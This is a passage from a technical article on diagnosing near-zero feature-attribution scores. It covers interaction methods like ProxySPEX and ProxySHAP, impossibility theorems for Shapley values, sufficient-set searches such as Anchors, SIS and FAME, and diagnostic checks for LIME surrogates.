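ProxySPEX next reads the Fourier coefficients from the trees. At each split, it averages the coefficients of the two branches and assigns half their difference to the same groups with the split feature added. For example, a tree for AND splits on feature 1 and then, if feature 1 is present, on feature 2. The branch with feature 1 present gives 1/2 + w₂/2, and the other gives 0. Combining them gives 1/4 + w₁/4 + w₂/4 + w₁w₂/4, as above. The largest coefficients, about 200 of them, matched the full set's R², and ProxySPEX can refit them to the original outputs for greater accuracy.

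ProxySPEX needed about a tenth as many model outputs as SPEX for the same R², but it was only about three times as fast for the review classifier and five times as fast for the image-and-text model. On average, its R² was 15% to 25% higher than that of a sparse linear surrogate, whose fit stopped improving as the number of copies grew. Removing the features that ProxySPEX ranked highest also changed the output over 20% more. For the question-answering tests, the main text names two Llama models with 8 billion parameters but the appendix names one with 3 billion, so it's unclear which model those figures are for.

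The assumption that lets ProxySPEX use less compute also makes it bad at finding features that matter only jointly. For three-way parity, splitting on any one feature doesn't reduce a tree's error, so the tree is no more likely to choose the three relevant features than any others. Butler and colleagues simulated a similar case, with ten random groups of five features and no effects from smaller groups, and acknowledge that boosted trees do badly on it. SPEX doesn't have this weakness because it identifies each group without looking for smaller ones first. SPEX is therefore the better choice for someone who suspects that interactions are behind an all-zero explanation and has enough compute to run it.

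Modelling interactions isn't always worthwhile. ProxySPEX can also score attention heads, which are components of a language model, by switching them off in various combinations. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) compares it with a method that ignores interactions, using both to find the heads that matter for arithmetic. The simpler method did about as well with 300 evaluations as ProxySPEX did with 500, and it searched 1,024 heads instead of 96. The comparison is somewhat unfair to ProxySPEX, whose original tests used 5,000 evaluations.

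### A successor that corrects its own surrogate

ProxySPEX reports the interactions of its trees, which may differ from those of the model. Thies and colleagues present ProxySHAP, which is meant to correct the difference. Like ProxySPEX, it fits boosted trees, but it uses a faster algorithm to calculate any of several interaction indices exactly from them. It then subtracts the trees' predictions from the model's outputs, estimates the interactions in the remainder with SHAP-IQ's sampling method, and adds these estimates to the trees' scores.

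In tests on 54 datasets of tables, images, text and graphs, ProxySHAP had a lower error than both ProxySPEX and the best regression-based method, often by orders of magnitude. The model explained was often a set of boosted trees, which may favour a method that also uses them, but the advantage remained for other kinds of model.

The correction could in principle recover a parity group that the trees missed, but in practice it works best for small groups and few features. For groups of up to k features, its variance can grow in proportion to n^(k−1)/m, where n is the number of features and m is the number of copies. Thies and colleagues recommend it for fewer than 30 features, or when m is much larger than n^(k−1). For groups of up to three words in a 200-word text, the second condition requires far more than 40,000 copies. In tests on matching images with captions, with about 60 to 72 features,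 the correction brought no improvement and made the calculation about ten times slower.

### What the impossibility theorems prove

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) shows that single-feature scores from many methods don't answer even simple questions about single features, which makes group scores matter more. One of its examples is a clinical-trial analysis in which researchers took Shapley values near zero to mean that an eligibility rule had no effect on the measured benefit of treatment.

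Their theorems apply to methods that are both complete and linear. A method is complete if its scores add up to the difference between the model's output for the input and its average output over some reference data. It is linear if, for a model that adds up separate curves, one for each feature, each feature's score depends only on its own curve. Shapley values have both properties, as does Integrated Gradients, which averages the model's gradient along a straight line from a reference input to the actual one.

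The main argument is that any score is compatible with any behaviour near the input. Suppose a loan model uses only income, an applicant earns $50,000, and there are two equally likely reference incomes, $20,000 and $100,000. One version of the model rises steadily from 0.45 at $45,000 to 0.55 at $55,000. Another outputs 0.5 throughout that range. Both output 0.3 at $20,000 and 0.7 at $100,000. The score for income is 0.5 − (0.3 + 0.7)/2 = 0 for both versions, although only the first responds to a small raise. Changing the outputs at the reference incomes to 0.1 and 0.5 gives both versions a score of 0.2 without changing their outputs near $50,000.

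No rule for interpreting the scores can therefore be reliable for all such models. If a rule is right at least 90% of the time for every model that responds to a feature, it is right at most 10% of the time for some model that doesn't, which is no better than guessing.

The proof assumes that the reference data include values of the feature outside the range of changes that the user cares about. It also assumes that the family of possible models can combine any behaviour inside that range with straight-line pieces outside it, which ordinary neural networks can do. The result is about the worst case, so it doesn't establish how often the scores are misleading for models that people train in practice.

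Bilodeau and colleagues therefore also ran experiments, training ten neural networks on each of several datasets. They tested whether attribution methods could be used to tell if raising or lowering a feature by up to 10% of its range would increase the output, and if the output was sensitive to the feature. Shapley values and Integrated Gradients did little better than guessing. Gradients and LIME could do better on simple tabular data, but for single pixels in images every method was about as good as guessing.

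The theorems don't cover LIME, whose coefficients need not add up to the total difference. They also don't rule out success for linear models, and Bilodeau and colleagues prove that the gradient answers questions about sufficiently small changes. For larger changes, they recommend testing the model directly by changing the feature many times and recording the outputs.

Scoring groups would not solve the loan example, which has only one feature. A complete list of group scores describes what happens when features are kept or replaced with reference values, so it doesn't describe the effect of a $5,000 raise. But group scores do help with correlated features. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) shows that they can represent some very simple functions of one correlated group of features, which single-feature scores can't.

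### Relevant features with a Shapley value of zero

Marques-Silva and Huang (2023) object to Shapley values on different grounds in *Explainability is NOT a Game*. They look for minimal sets of features whose values guarantee the prediction, whatever values the other features take. They call a feature relevant if it belongs to at least one of these sets.

Their main example is a decision tree with four yes-or-no features. It outputs 1 if feature 1 is 0 and exactly one of the other three features is 1. When all four features are 0, the values of features 2, 3 and 4 alone guarantee an output of 0, so feature 1 is irrelevant. Yet if removing a feature means averaging over both of its possible values, feature 1 has the largest Shapley value, 0.172, while the relevant features have −0.120 each.

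The opposite error also occurs, in which a relevant feature gets a Shapley value of exactly zero. In a check of all 65,534 non-constant rules with four yes-or-no features, this happened for at least one input in 7,800 of the rules (11.9%). *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) describes the same failure, and *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) gives larger examples in which a relevant feature's positive and negative contributions cancel.

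Marques-Silva and Huang conclude that Shapley values are fundamentally flawed as explanations. They anticipate the reply that the opposite signs in their example explain the ranking, and answer that feature 1 plays no part in producing or changing the prediction. A stronger reply is that Shapley values and relevance measure different things. Knowing that feature 1 is 0 raises the tree's average output from 3/16 to 3/8, and a Shapley value is meant to include such effects, while relevance concerns only what guarantees this particular prediction. The 11.9% also counts every possible rule equally, and trained models are unlikely to resemble randomly chosen rules. The criticism hasn't displaced the method, since Thies and colleagues still call game theory the "de facto standard" in 2026.

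These examples can't explain why every feature would score zero. Shapley values add up to the difference between a rule's output and its average output over all possible inputs. For a non-constant rule that outputs 0 or 1, that difference is never zero, so at least one feature must have a nonzero value.

For a single zero, however, pair scores can supply what is missing. Suppose a model has three yes-or-no features, and removing a feature switches it to its other value. The outputs are:

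| Features kept | none | 1 | 2 | 3 | 1 and 2 | 1 and 3 | 2 and 3 | all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Adding feature 1 raises the output by 1 if only feature 2 is present, lowers it by 1 if only feature 3 is present, and otherwise does nothing. Its single-removal effect, its Shapley value, and its surrogate coefficient at every keep probability are all zero. Yet feature 1 is relevant, because keeping features 1 and 2 guarantees an output of 1, as does keeping features 2 and 3. The interaction of features 1 and 2 is +1 whether or not feature 3 is present, and the interaction of features 1 and 3 is −1 whether or not feature 2 is present. These pair scores correctly indicate that feature 1 works together with feature 2 and can replace feature 3.

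## Can a search find sets of features that are enough for the prediction?

Some tools return a set of features instead of scores. A typical result is a list of three words with the claim that these words alone are enough for the prediction. This claim can be true even when every word in the text has a score near zero.

### Sufficient and necessary sets

A set of features is sufficient if the prediction stays the same when all other features are removed, and necessary if removing only that set changes the prediction. *Unifying Formal Explanations* (Bassan, Huang and Katz, 2026) calls a sufficient set a sufficient reason and a necessary set a contrastive reason. The useful sets are the minimal ones, which stop being sufficient or necessary if they lose any feature.

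Suppose a model outputs 1 if at least one of three features is present, and the input has all three. Keeping any one of them preserves the output, so each feature alone is sufficient. Changing the output requires removing all three, so the only necessary set is all three together. If the model instead outputs 1 only when all three features are present, removing any one changes the output, so each feature alone is necessary and the only sufficient set is all three together.

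| The model outputs 1 if it has | Minimal sufficient sets | Minimal necessary sets | Single-removal effect | Surrogate coefficient, q = 1/2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| at least one feature | {1}, {2}, {3} | {1, 2, 3} | 0 | 0.25 |
| at least two features | {1, 2}, {1, 3}, {2, 3} | {1, 2}, {1, 3}, {2, 3} | 0 | 0.5 |
| all three features | {1, 2, 3} | {1}, {2}, {3} | 1 | 0.25 |

LIME's coefficients don't distinguish the top row from the bottom one, but the sufficient sets do, and interaction scores would too. If removing any one feature doesn't change the prediction, no single feature is necessary, but each may still be enough on its own.

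Whether a set is sufficient also depends on what happens to the other features. Bassan, Eliav and Gur (2025) distinguish three versions of sufficiency in *Explain Yourself, Briefly! Self-Explaining Neural Networks with Concise Sufficient Reasons*. The other features may be set to a fixed reference value, given random values (where the prediction must stay the same most of the time), or allowed to take any value in some range. Under three-way parity, keeping one feature and removing two gives an output of 1, the same as for the full input, so that feature is sufficient under the fixed-reference version. If the other two can each be present or missing, only the full set of three is sufficient.

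### Anchors

*Nothing Else Matters* (2016), by LIME's developers, introduced anchors, which are rules made of conditions that the input meets, such as "the text contains 'not' and 'bad'". A rule's precision is the share of matching altered copies of the input that get the same predicted class as the original. Its coverage is the share of all sampled inputs that meet the conditions. According to *MAnchors* (2025), the Anchors method looks for the rule with the largest coverage among those that very probably reach a chosen precision.

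For text, *Comparing Feature Importance and Rule Extraction for Interpretability on Text Data* (2022) gives the default precision as 95%. *Understanding Post-hoc Explainers* (2023) explains that the default code looks for the shortest rule instead of measuring coverage, because shorter rules tend to apply to more texts.

The search starts with an empty rule and tries adding each possible condition. For each candidate rule, it makes copies of the input that keep the rule's words and randomly change the others, then estimates the rule's precision, which is how often the prediction stays the same. Estimating every candidate's precision accurately would take too many model outputs, so the search draws more copies for candidates it can't yet tell apart. It keeps a few of the best rules, adds another condition to each, and repeats until one reaches the required precision.

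An anchor can include a feature that LIME scores near zero. In the earlier example of a sentiment model, "bad" had a coefficient of only 0.05 in "not bad". If an output above 0.5 counts as favourable and each word that isn't held fixed appears in half of the copies, holding only one of the two words fixed preserves the label in 50% of copies. Holding both fixed always preserves it, so the anchor contains both words.

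Interchangeable features are harder for Anchors. In the review with ten words of praise, a copy loses all ten only once in 1,024 times, so even a rule with no conditions has a precision of 99.9%. That is then the shortest acceptable rule, and it is no more informative than LIME's zeros. The same happens with as few as five interchangeable words.

With parity, a rule's precision stays at 50% until the rule includes every relevant feature, so a search that adds one condition at a time gets no indication that it is getting closer.

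### Removing features until few are left

Carter, Mueller and colleagues (2018), in *What made you do this?*, work in the opposite direction. Their method, called sufficient input subsets (SIS), looks for small sets that keep the model's output above a chosen threshold:

1. Try replacing each remaining feature with its average value, and permanently remove the one whose loss lowers the output least.
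2. Repeat until no features remain.
3. Put the features back, starting with the last one removed, until the output reaches the threshold. These features form a sufficient set.
4. Remove that set from the input and search the remaining features for another. Stop when they no longer reach the threshold together.

The search keeps removing features even after the output falls below the threshold, because the output can rise again as more are removed. Stopping early could miss a smaller set that is enough for the prediction.

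For the ten words of praise, SIS finds ten sets of one word each. These sets describe the model much better than ten scores near zero, but finding them requires many more model outputs. For a 200-word review, the first set requires 20,100 outputs and all ten require about 190,000, while LIME uses 5,000 by default.

Carter and colleagues prove that no set found by SIS stays sufficient if it loses any one feature, and that removing all the sets together changes the decision. They don't guarantee that a set is as small as possible, since it might still be sufficient after losing two features at once. SIS also returns nothing if the reference input already reaches the threshold. Under the "both equal" rule, for example, an input with neither feature gets the same output as one with both.

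An input can have far more sufficient sets than SIS lists. In the earlier saturation example, ten features each added 0.8 to the log-odds. Any three of them give a probability of 0.92, so with a threshold of 0.9 there are 120 minimal sufficient sets. SIS returns only three because its sets can't overlap, and it leaves out one feature that contributes as much as each of the other nine. Carter and colleagues chose non-overlapping sets to keep the search feasible and the list short.

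One test of SIS used 422 neural networks that predict whether a protein binds to a stretch of DNA. Biologists already know the binding patterns, which gave the test an independent standard. The SIS sets matched these patterns more closely than sets from the other methods did. This result supports SIS if the networks use the known patterns, which is likely but not certain for accurate networks.

### Proving that a set is enough

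Anchors and SIS rely on the altered copies they happen to test. Logic-based methods instead prove that no allowed change to the other features can alter the prediction. *Explaining, Fast and Slow* (2025) describes the usual procedure, which starts with every feature fixed and frees them one at a time. After each step, a program called a verifier either proves that the prediction cannot change or finds a counterexample. If it finds a counterexample, the procedure fixes that feature again; otherwise the feature stays free. Once every feature has been tried, those still fixed form a minimal sufficient set.

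Searching in a different order can lead to a different set, and *Bound Propagation meets Constraint Simplification* (2026) notes that one input may have several minimal sets. A minimal set is also not necessarily the smallest. For example, if feature 1 is sufficient alone and features 2 and 3 are sufficient only as a pair, then {1} and {2, 3} are both minimal.

Finding the smallest set of features that is enough for the prediction is NP-hard even for a single decision tree, so no known algorithm is fast in every case. *Explaining k-Nearest Neighbors* (2025) proves similar results for classifiers that copy the labels of the most similar training examples. Accepting 95% certainty instead of a proof doesn't make the problem easier. Removing one feature might lower the certainty to 94% and removing a second might raise it to 96%, so a procedure that stops at the first failure can miss a smaller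 set. Bassan, Huang and Katz show that this can happen for explanations of single predictions.

These methods can also be slow. For one kind of network, *Binary Spiking Neural Networks as Causal Models* (2026) reports that finding an explanation took hours with one type of solver, so the researchers switched to another.

*FAME* (Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues, 2026) saves time by freeing many pixels at once, which means letting them all vary. It has to consider them together because two pixels can be "individually irrelevant yet jointly critical", as interchangeable features are. FAME calculates an upper limit on how much each pixel could help a rival class. If the limits for a group of pixels add up to less than the predicted class's lead, the whole group can vary without changing the prediction. The limits can be overestimates, so FAME may keep some pixels that it could have freed.

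They compared FAME with VERIX+, the leading earlier method, on a laptop-class processor. The table gives the average number of pixels in a set and the average time to find it:

| Pictures and network | VERIX+ | FAME | FAME followed by VERIX+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, fully connected | 280 in 14 s | 225 in 9 s | 224 in 14 s |
| Digits, convolutional | 160 in 57 s | 122 in 6 s | 114 in 34 s |
| Traffic signs, fully connected | 313 in 56 s | 333 in 5 s | 333 in 9 s |
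| Traffic signs, convolutional | 338 in 185 s | 322 in 7 s | 322 in 138 s |

FAME was faster for all four networks, and Boumazouza and colleagues describe it as much faster. They also state that its sets are consistently smaller, but its sets for the fully connected traffic-sign network were larger. FAME also produced what they believe are the first logic-based explanations for a ResNet, a deeper kind of network, on small colour photographs.

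These proofs cover only small changes to the pixels outside the set, at most 0.05 for digits and 0.01 for traffic signs on a brightness scale from 0 to 1, whereas LIME replaces whole patches. The sets still contain 15% to 36% of a digit's 784 pixels, because the prediction has to stay the same under the worst combination of changes. *EXP-CAM* (2025) finds its sets by optimisation instead of proof, and 1% to 2% of the pixels were enough to preserve both the label and the confidence.

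If no allowed change to the input alters the predicted class, the minimal sufficient set is empty. Finding an empty set for an input whose features all score near zero would prove that the predicted class is constant across the allowed changes, although its probability could still vary. Boumazouza and colleagues left images with empty sets out of their averages.

Using fewer, larger features could make logic-based sets easier to read. *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models* (2026) looks for sets of recognisable concepts instead of pixels, including sets that change the prediction when erased.

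### Searching compared with ranking by score

A user could also build a set from the features with LIME's highest scores. In *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021) tested whether searching for sets works better. They trained BERT classifiers on six text datasets, explained 500 texts from each, and usually limited each method to 1,000 passes through the model.

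Their sufficiency measure is how much the predicted class's probability falls when only the chosen words remain, so lower is better. Their comprehensiveness measure is how much it falls when the chosen words are removed, so higher is better. They averaged both measures over sets containing between 5% and 50% of the text.

They introduced four search methods. Gradient Search and Taylor Search use the model's gradients to choose words. Ordered Search tries sets in an order based on LIME's scores. Parallel Local Search starts from ten random sets, makes small changes to each, and keeps the changes that improve the result. For comparison, random search simply tries random sets and keeps the best. The results for five of the datasets, in percentage points, were:

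| Method (sufficiency / comprehensiveness) | SNLI | BoolQ | Evidence Inference | FEVER | MultiRC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 20.0 / 82.2 | 2.2 / 52.0 | −16.1 / 47.6 | −0.2 / 33.9 | −5.2 / 39.8 |
| Integrated Gradients | 43.8 / 34.0 | 20.8 / 16.8 | 1.2 / 26.5 | 9.7 / 17.8 | 13.2 / 15.5 |
| Anchors | 11.9 / 55.7 | 12.0 / 29.9 | 7.1 / 25.0 | 6.2 / 20.8 | 5.4 / 24.5 |
| Gradient Search | 17.6 / 53.2 | 5.1 / 30.0 | −10.6 / 31.7 | 0.7 / 19.3 | −0.1 / 20.2 |
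| Taylor Search | 6.9 / 73.2 | 6.0 / 46.3 | −4.6 / 42.0 | 4.2 / 24.5 | 7.5 / 30.8 |
| Ordered Search | −1.5 / 87.8 | 0.1 / 51.6 | −16.8 / 45.4 | −1.3 / 31.8 | −6.4 / 35.7 |
| Random search | −1.5 / 87.4 | −0.6 / 55.8 | −17.1 / 42.8 | −1.5 / 32.5 | −7.4 / 35.3 |
| Parallel Local Search | −1.7 / 88.0 | −1.2 / 72.8 | −20.8 / 56.3 | −2.0 / 37.7 | −10.2 / 40.0 |

Parallel Local Search was the only method that consistently beat random search. Random search found better sufficient sets than LIME or Anchors on all five datasets. But the comparison favours searching, because most of the search methods directly optimise the quantity that the test measures, while LIME estimates average effects. The results show that LIME's top words often aren't the best set, but their coefficients may still be correct.

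Hase and colleagues also compared five ways to remove words: deleting them, replacing them with BERT's mask token, setting their internal vectors to zero, stopping the model from attending to them, and averaging over likely replacements. They removed the same random words each way and measured the loss of accuracy. Using the mask token or blocking attention lowered accuracy least. Compared with the best method, accuracy was up to 10 points lower with zero vectors, up to 5 points lower with deletion, and often more than 10 points lower with likely replacements. They treat a larger loss as a sign of a more unnatural input. This inference is doubtful for likely replacements, which can lower accuracy by changing a text's meaning while keeping it natural.

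They argue that a model's response to unfamiliar inputs depends partly on its random starting weights, which people don't expect an explanation to reflect. To address this, they train the model on masked copies as well as intact texts. This lowered ordinary accuracy by 0.7 points on average but made the models up to 23 points more accurate on texts with missing words. It also nearly eliminated the differences between the removal methods they retested.

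### Confident predictions from meaningless fragments

A small sufficient set may make no sense to a person. In *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult*, Feng, Wallace and colleagues (2018) repeatedly removed the least important words from a model's input as long as its answer stayed the same. One model used a paragraph about Nikola Tesla to answer the question "What did Tesla spend Astor's money on?" When they had reduced the question to "did", the model's confidence in the correct answer had risen from 0.78 to 0.91.

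Across three tasks, the shortened inputs averaged 1.5 to 2.3 words. With these inputs, people's scores fell from 81% to 32% on reading-comprehension questions and from 76% to 41% on questions about pictures. The models still had the whole paragraph or picture, which may have made one answer likely whatever the question was. But Feng and colleagues report similar results for tasks with a single input, such as classifying reviews.

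They then trained the models to be uncertain about the shortened inputs. Ordinary accuracy barely changed. The shortened reading-comprehension questions grew from 2.3 to 5.0 words, and people's scores on them rose to 52%. Hase and colleagues did the opposite when they trained models on masked copies, because that training rewards a model for giving a fragment the original label. On four of the five datasets in the table above, the best feature sets preserved the model's confidence about as well after that training as before.

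*Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies* (Carter, Jain and colleagues, 2020) reports the same problem in images. For small photographs of ten kinds of object, less than 5% of the pixels was enough on average for 99% confidence. One network correctly classified 95.2% of the intact pictures and 94.8% of the pictures reduced to a chosen 5% of their pixels. Four people correctly classified only 19.2% of such fragments. For larger photographs, about 9% of the picture, often from the background or border, was enough for 90% confidence.

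New networks trained only on the 5% fragments classified about 95% of the test fragments correctly. Carter and colleagues conclude that the fragments contain real patterns in the data. However, the choice of pixels in each test picture depended on the first network's prediction, so the pixels' positions may have revealed the answer, as in the objection to ROAR. Networks trained on a random 5% of the pixels, where positions reveal nothing, reached only about 51%, though that is still much better than guessing.

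The fragments were also specific to the network that produced them. Other networks trained on intact pictures recognised only 26% to 29% of one network's fragments. The search method also affected which pixels appeared in a fragment. For example, a cluster of pixels along the bottom border came only from the way the search broke ties.

More recent tests confirm that a set can be sufficient under one kind of replacement and not another. Bassan, Eliav and Gur found sets of pixels for handwritten digits and measured how often each set preserved the prediction when they changed the remaining pixels in three ways:

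| Method | Share of pixels in the set | Small worst-case changes | Random values | All set to zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anchors | 9.0% | 97.5% | 91.1% | 16.1% |
| SIS | 2.4% | 98.1% | 90.7% | 46.1% |

On sentence pairs, the sets of words that Anchors found preserved the prediction only 35% of the time when random words replaced the other words. The default target for Anchors is 95%, but that target applies only to altered copies of the input produced by its own sampling method.

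One method trains a network to output a sufficient set along with each prediction. During training, the network processes each input a second time with the features outside the set altered. It receives one penalty if the prediction changes and another for large sets. On large photographs, the sets averaged 0.46% of the picture and preserved the prediction under small worst-case changes 81% of the time. Producing a set took a fraction of a millisecond, compared with more than four minutes for SIS, but the network's accuracy fell by 4.7%. The method also requires training a new model, so it can't explain near-zero scores for a model already in use.

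## Which tests tell the causes apart?

A few model outputs are enough to rule out several causes of a near-zero explanation, so it makes sense to check those outputs before refitting the surrogate. The table lists each cause and the result to expect from it.

| Cause | Log-odds instead of probabilities | Everything removed at once | R² on fresh copies | What brings the scores back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
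| Constant model | still zero | no change | undefined | nothing |
| Hard labels | not available from labels | label may change | usually near 0 | passing probabilities |
| Saturated probabilities | clear scores | output changes | moderate | log-odds |
| Ridge penalty too strong | still near zero | output usually changes | near 0 | a smaller penalty, or copies drawn near the input |
| Bins that cancel | still near zero | no change on average | near 0 | a different number of bins |
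| Features that can replace one another | still small | output changes | near 0 | removing most features |
| Many features, all necessary | still small | output changes | near 0 | removing only a few features |
| Effects that cancel, as in parity | still zero | may not change | near 0 | removing either most features or only a few |

All the checks can be run on one example. A review has 200 distinct words, ten of them words of praise. The model gives it a 0.99 probability of being favourable if at least one of the ten is present and 0.01 if none is. The explainer makes copies of the review, keeping each word with probability q = 1/2. With unlimited copies, each word of praise scores 0.0019, every other word scores 0, and the surrogate's R² is 0.01.

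### Checks that need only a few outputs

The first test is to compare the model's accuracy with that of a constant classifier. If half the test reviews are favourable, a constant classifier gets 50% right, so an accuracy of 97% rules one out. If the classes are unbalanced, balanced accuracy or AUC is a better measure.

The next test is to run the original and a dozen altered copies through the exact function that the explainer receives, and print the results. If they are all 0 or 1, the function is probably returning labels. The printed number should also belong to the class that needs explaining. In the example, the dozen copies will almost certainly all get 0.99, because hardly any copy lacks all ten words of praise. This shows that the function returns probabilities, but the output looks flat so far.

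Switching from probabilities to log-odds raises the score for each word of praise from 0.0019 to 0.018 but leaves R² at 0.01, because the output has only two values and the switch just rescales them. In the saturated model from earlier, where ten features each add 0.8 to the log-odds, the same switch raises R² from 0.63 to 1. This check therefore separates evidence that adds up from evidence that is interchangeable, although removing a single feature has almost no effect in either case.

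The next test is to remove every word. The empty review gets 0.01, so the output does change when enough words are removed. This is the first sign in the example that the zeros are misleading, but it doesn't identify the words responsible. The test can also miss a real effect if the model happens to give the empty text the same output as the original, as under the "both equal" rule.

### What the intercept adds to R²

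The intercept is the surrogate's output for a copy of the input with every feature removed, and the intercept plus all the coefficients is its output for the original input. We can compare both with the model's outputs for those two inputs. The table makes this comparison at q = 1/2 for the ten words of praise and for three other models.

| Model | Original: surrogate / model | Everything removed: surrogate / model | R² |
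|---|---|---|---|
| Any one of ten words is enough | 0.999 / 0.99 | 0.979 / 0.01 | 0.01 |
| All ten words are necessary | 0.02 / 0.99 | 0.001 / 0.01 | 0.01 |
| "Both equal", two words | 0.50 / 0.99 | 0.50 / 0.99 | 0 |
| Saturated sum of ten features | 1.09 / 0.9997 | 0.84 / 0.50 | 0.63 |

The top two rows have identical coefficients and R², but the surrogate goes wrong on different texts. It is badly wrong for the empty text when any one word is enough, and for the original when all ten are necessary. In each case, it is nearly right for the other text.

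*On the Art and Science of Explainable Machine Learning* (Hall, 2018) recommends always checking the intercept and a measure of fit, and says a poor fit is often a sign of strong nonlinearity or complex interactions. That is right for the ten words, but the ridge penalty can produce an equally poor fit when the model is perfectly linear. Hall's figures for three predictions also show that R² is a weak guide to the surrogate's error at the input. When R² was 0.72, 0.57 and 0.40, the surrogate missed the model's output by 0.03, 0.17 and 0.04 respectively.

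In one example from the tutorial for eli5's *TextExplainer*, the surrogate's fit does reveal a missing feature. A made-up classifier assigns a message to medicine if its length in characters is odd or if it contains the word "medication". The explainer found "medication" but had no feature for the length. On held-out copies, the surrogate agreed with the model on the class only 79% of the time, compared with 99% for a surrogate of an ordinary classifier. Adding a feature for odd length raised agreement to 100%.

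### When R² is undefined or misleading

If the model's output is the same for every copy, R² is 0/0. According to scikit-learn's documentation, *r2_score* then returns 1.0 if the predictions are exactly right and 0.0 if they are not, even if the error is only 10⁻⁸. LIME takes its R² from this library, so a flat output can score 1.0 or 0.0 depending on rounding. The same can happen with the review if, by chance, no copy lacks all ten words of praise. Printing the smallest and largest outputs shows whether the output was flat.

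R² also depends on which copies the user measures it on. A regression on 200 words fitted to 5,000 copies will explain about 4% of the variance (200/5,000) even in pure noise. For the example review, R² would be about 0.05 on the copies used for fitting and about −0.03 on new ones. As Bouyahia and Kalogeratos note, a negative value means the surrogate predicts worse than a constant.

When the perturbed copies of an input are too similar, class agreement overstates how well the surrogate matches the model. When eli5 changed at most three characters per copy, the surrogate predicted the same class as the model 99.9% of the time, but its probabilities were far from the model's. Nearly all the copies belonged to one class, so the surrogate could match the model's class even though it had learned little.

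Finally, R² averages over the copies, few of which may be close to the input. For the rule that needs all ten words, the surrogate's mean squared error is about 0.0009, but its error at the original input is 0.97. The mean is low because the model outputs 0.01 for nearly every copy and the surrogate predicts close to that.

### Target-Model Skill

Burger (2026), in *Target-Model Skill in Explainable AI*, measured this problem and proposed a score that makes the comparison with a constant explicit:

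skill = 1 − (surrogate's mean squared error) / (reference's mean squared error)

Both errors are differences from the model's output, averaged over a set of inputs that the user chooses. The reference can be any simple predictor. If the reference is the average output over those inputs, the skill score is the ordinary unweighted R². The new score also requires the user to state the reference and the region.

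In one experiment, Burger trained a small neural network on two interlocking crescents and explained 50 points near its decision boundary, using the average output as the reference. Over the whole neighbourhood, the mean squared error was 0.054 and the skill was 0.74, but within 0.3 of the explained point, the error rose to 0.109 and the skill fell to 0.26. Only 4.3% of the copies were that close, so they hardly affected the average over the neighbourhood. *Defining Locality for Surrogates in Post-hoc Interpretablity* had already proposed measuring fit within a chosen radius for the same reason.

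Burger recommends reporting three diagnostics separately: how well the surrogate agrees with the model, whether the altered copies are valid inputs, and how much the explanation changes with the sampling procedure. To test all three, Burger trained random forests on six features from Adult, a collection of census records. Burger then took 25 people from each of ten random splits of the data and evaluated each person's surrogate on the 50 most similar people held out from training.

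| | Copies drawn from similar real people | Second draw from the same people | Same people, columns shuffled | LIME's own sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean squared error on similar people | 0.0064 | 0.0064 | 0.0066 | 0.0172 |
| Average error at the input | 0.043 | 0.044 | 0.034 | 0.089 |
| Top feature differs from first column | – | 8% | 20% | 90% |
| Copies that a detector flagged as unusual | 4% | 4% | 5% | 36% |
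| Surrogate outputs below 0 or above 1 | 4% | 4% | 4% | 18% |

LIME's sampling had the larger error in all ten splits. But the comparison favours the other methods, because they draw copies from the kind of people used in the test, while LIME draws from the whole range of the training data. Burger also turned off LIME's binning and used 1,500 copies and a penalty of 0.2, so these results aren't for the default settings. Only 0.2% of LIME's copies were physically impossible, but in a separate test with five numeric features, adding random noise produced impossible values, such as negative capital gains, in 73% of copies.

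The shuffled columns are more relevant to near-zero scores. Shuffling changed the top feature for a fifth of the people but barely changed the error, so a good fit doesn't guarantee the right coefficients.

For the Adult data, Burger reports errors but no skill scores, so the results don't show whether LIME's surrogates predict better than a constant. That comparison matters most when all the feature scores are near zero. In the ten-word example, the surrogate's mean squared error is 0.0009, lower than any in the table, yet its skill relative to the average output is only 0.01.

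### Changing how much the explainer removes

A feature that others can replace has almost no effect when the keep probability q is high, but it may determine the prediction by itself when q is low, because almost all the other features are missing. Running the explainer at several values of q therefore gives a different pattern for each cause. The table shows the coefficients fitted without a penalty. The first three models output either 0.99 or 0.01.

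| Keep probability q | Any one of ten is enough | All ten are necessary | "Both equal", two words | Saturated sum of ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.38 | 10⁻⁹ | −0.78 | 0.15 |
| 0.3 | 0.04 | 0.00002 | −0.39 | 0.07 |
| 0.5 | 0.002 | 0.002 | 0 | 0.02 |
| 0.7 | 0.00002 | 0.04 | 0.39 | 0.006 |
| 0.9 | 10⁻⁹ | 0.38 | 0.78 | 0.001 |

This is the check that reveals the cause for the ten words of praise. At q = 0.1, the ten words score 0.38 each, the other 190 score about zero, and R² is 0.59. A thousand copies are enough for the ten to stand out clearly. The saturated sum also scores highest at q = 0.1, but the log-odds check has already ruled it out.

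Narrowing LIME's kernel tests only the upper half of this range. If the explainer keeps each word with probability 1/2, the kernel can raise q above 1/2 but can't lower it. A narrower kernel restores the scores for "both equal" and shrinks those for the ten words further. To test q below 1/2, the user has to draw copies that keep fewer words and weight them equally. These copies are less natural, so the user should check a result at q = 0.1 by removing the same words from an otherwise intact text.

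For the ten words, R² falls from 0.01 at q = 0.5 to about 10⁻⁸ at q = 0.9, which is also contrary to a common expectation about fit. *OptiLIME* (2020) argues that a narrower kernel should give a higher R² for a differentiable model, and supports this with a one-variable example.

Zhang, Song and colleagues (2019) varied the radius on data with a known structure in *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* A decision tree divided the data into six regions, and in each region three of the eight features determined the label. They ran LIME 100 times on one point from each region. At the usual radius, LIME mostly picked the features that separated the regions. When they repeated the test on one of the points with a radius ten times smaller, LIME recovered a clear signal from the three features that mattered there.

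### Keeping the ridge penalty out of the test

If the user changes q by narrowing LIME's kernel, the ridge penalty eventually shrinks every score toward zero, whatever caused the original near-zero scores. To detect this effect, the user can refit the surrogate with the same copies and weights, but replace the model's outputs with the share of features each copy retains. With ten features and no penalty, every coefficient should be 0.10 at any kernel width, so a lower value is due to the penalty. This control needs no further outputs from the model.

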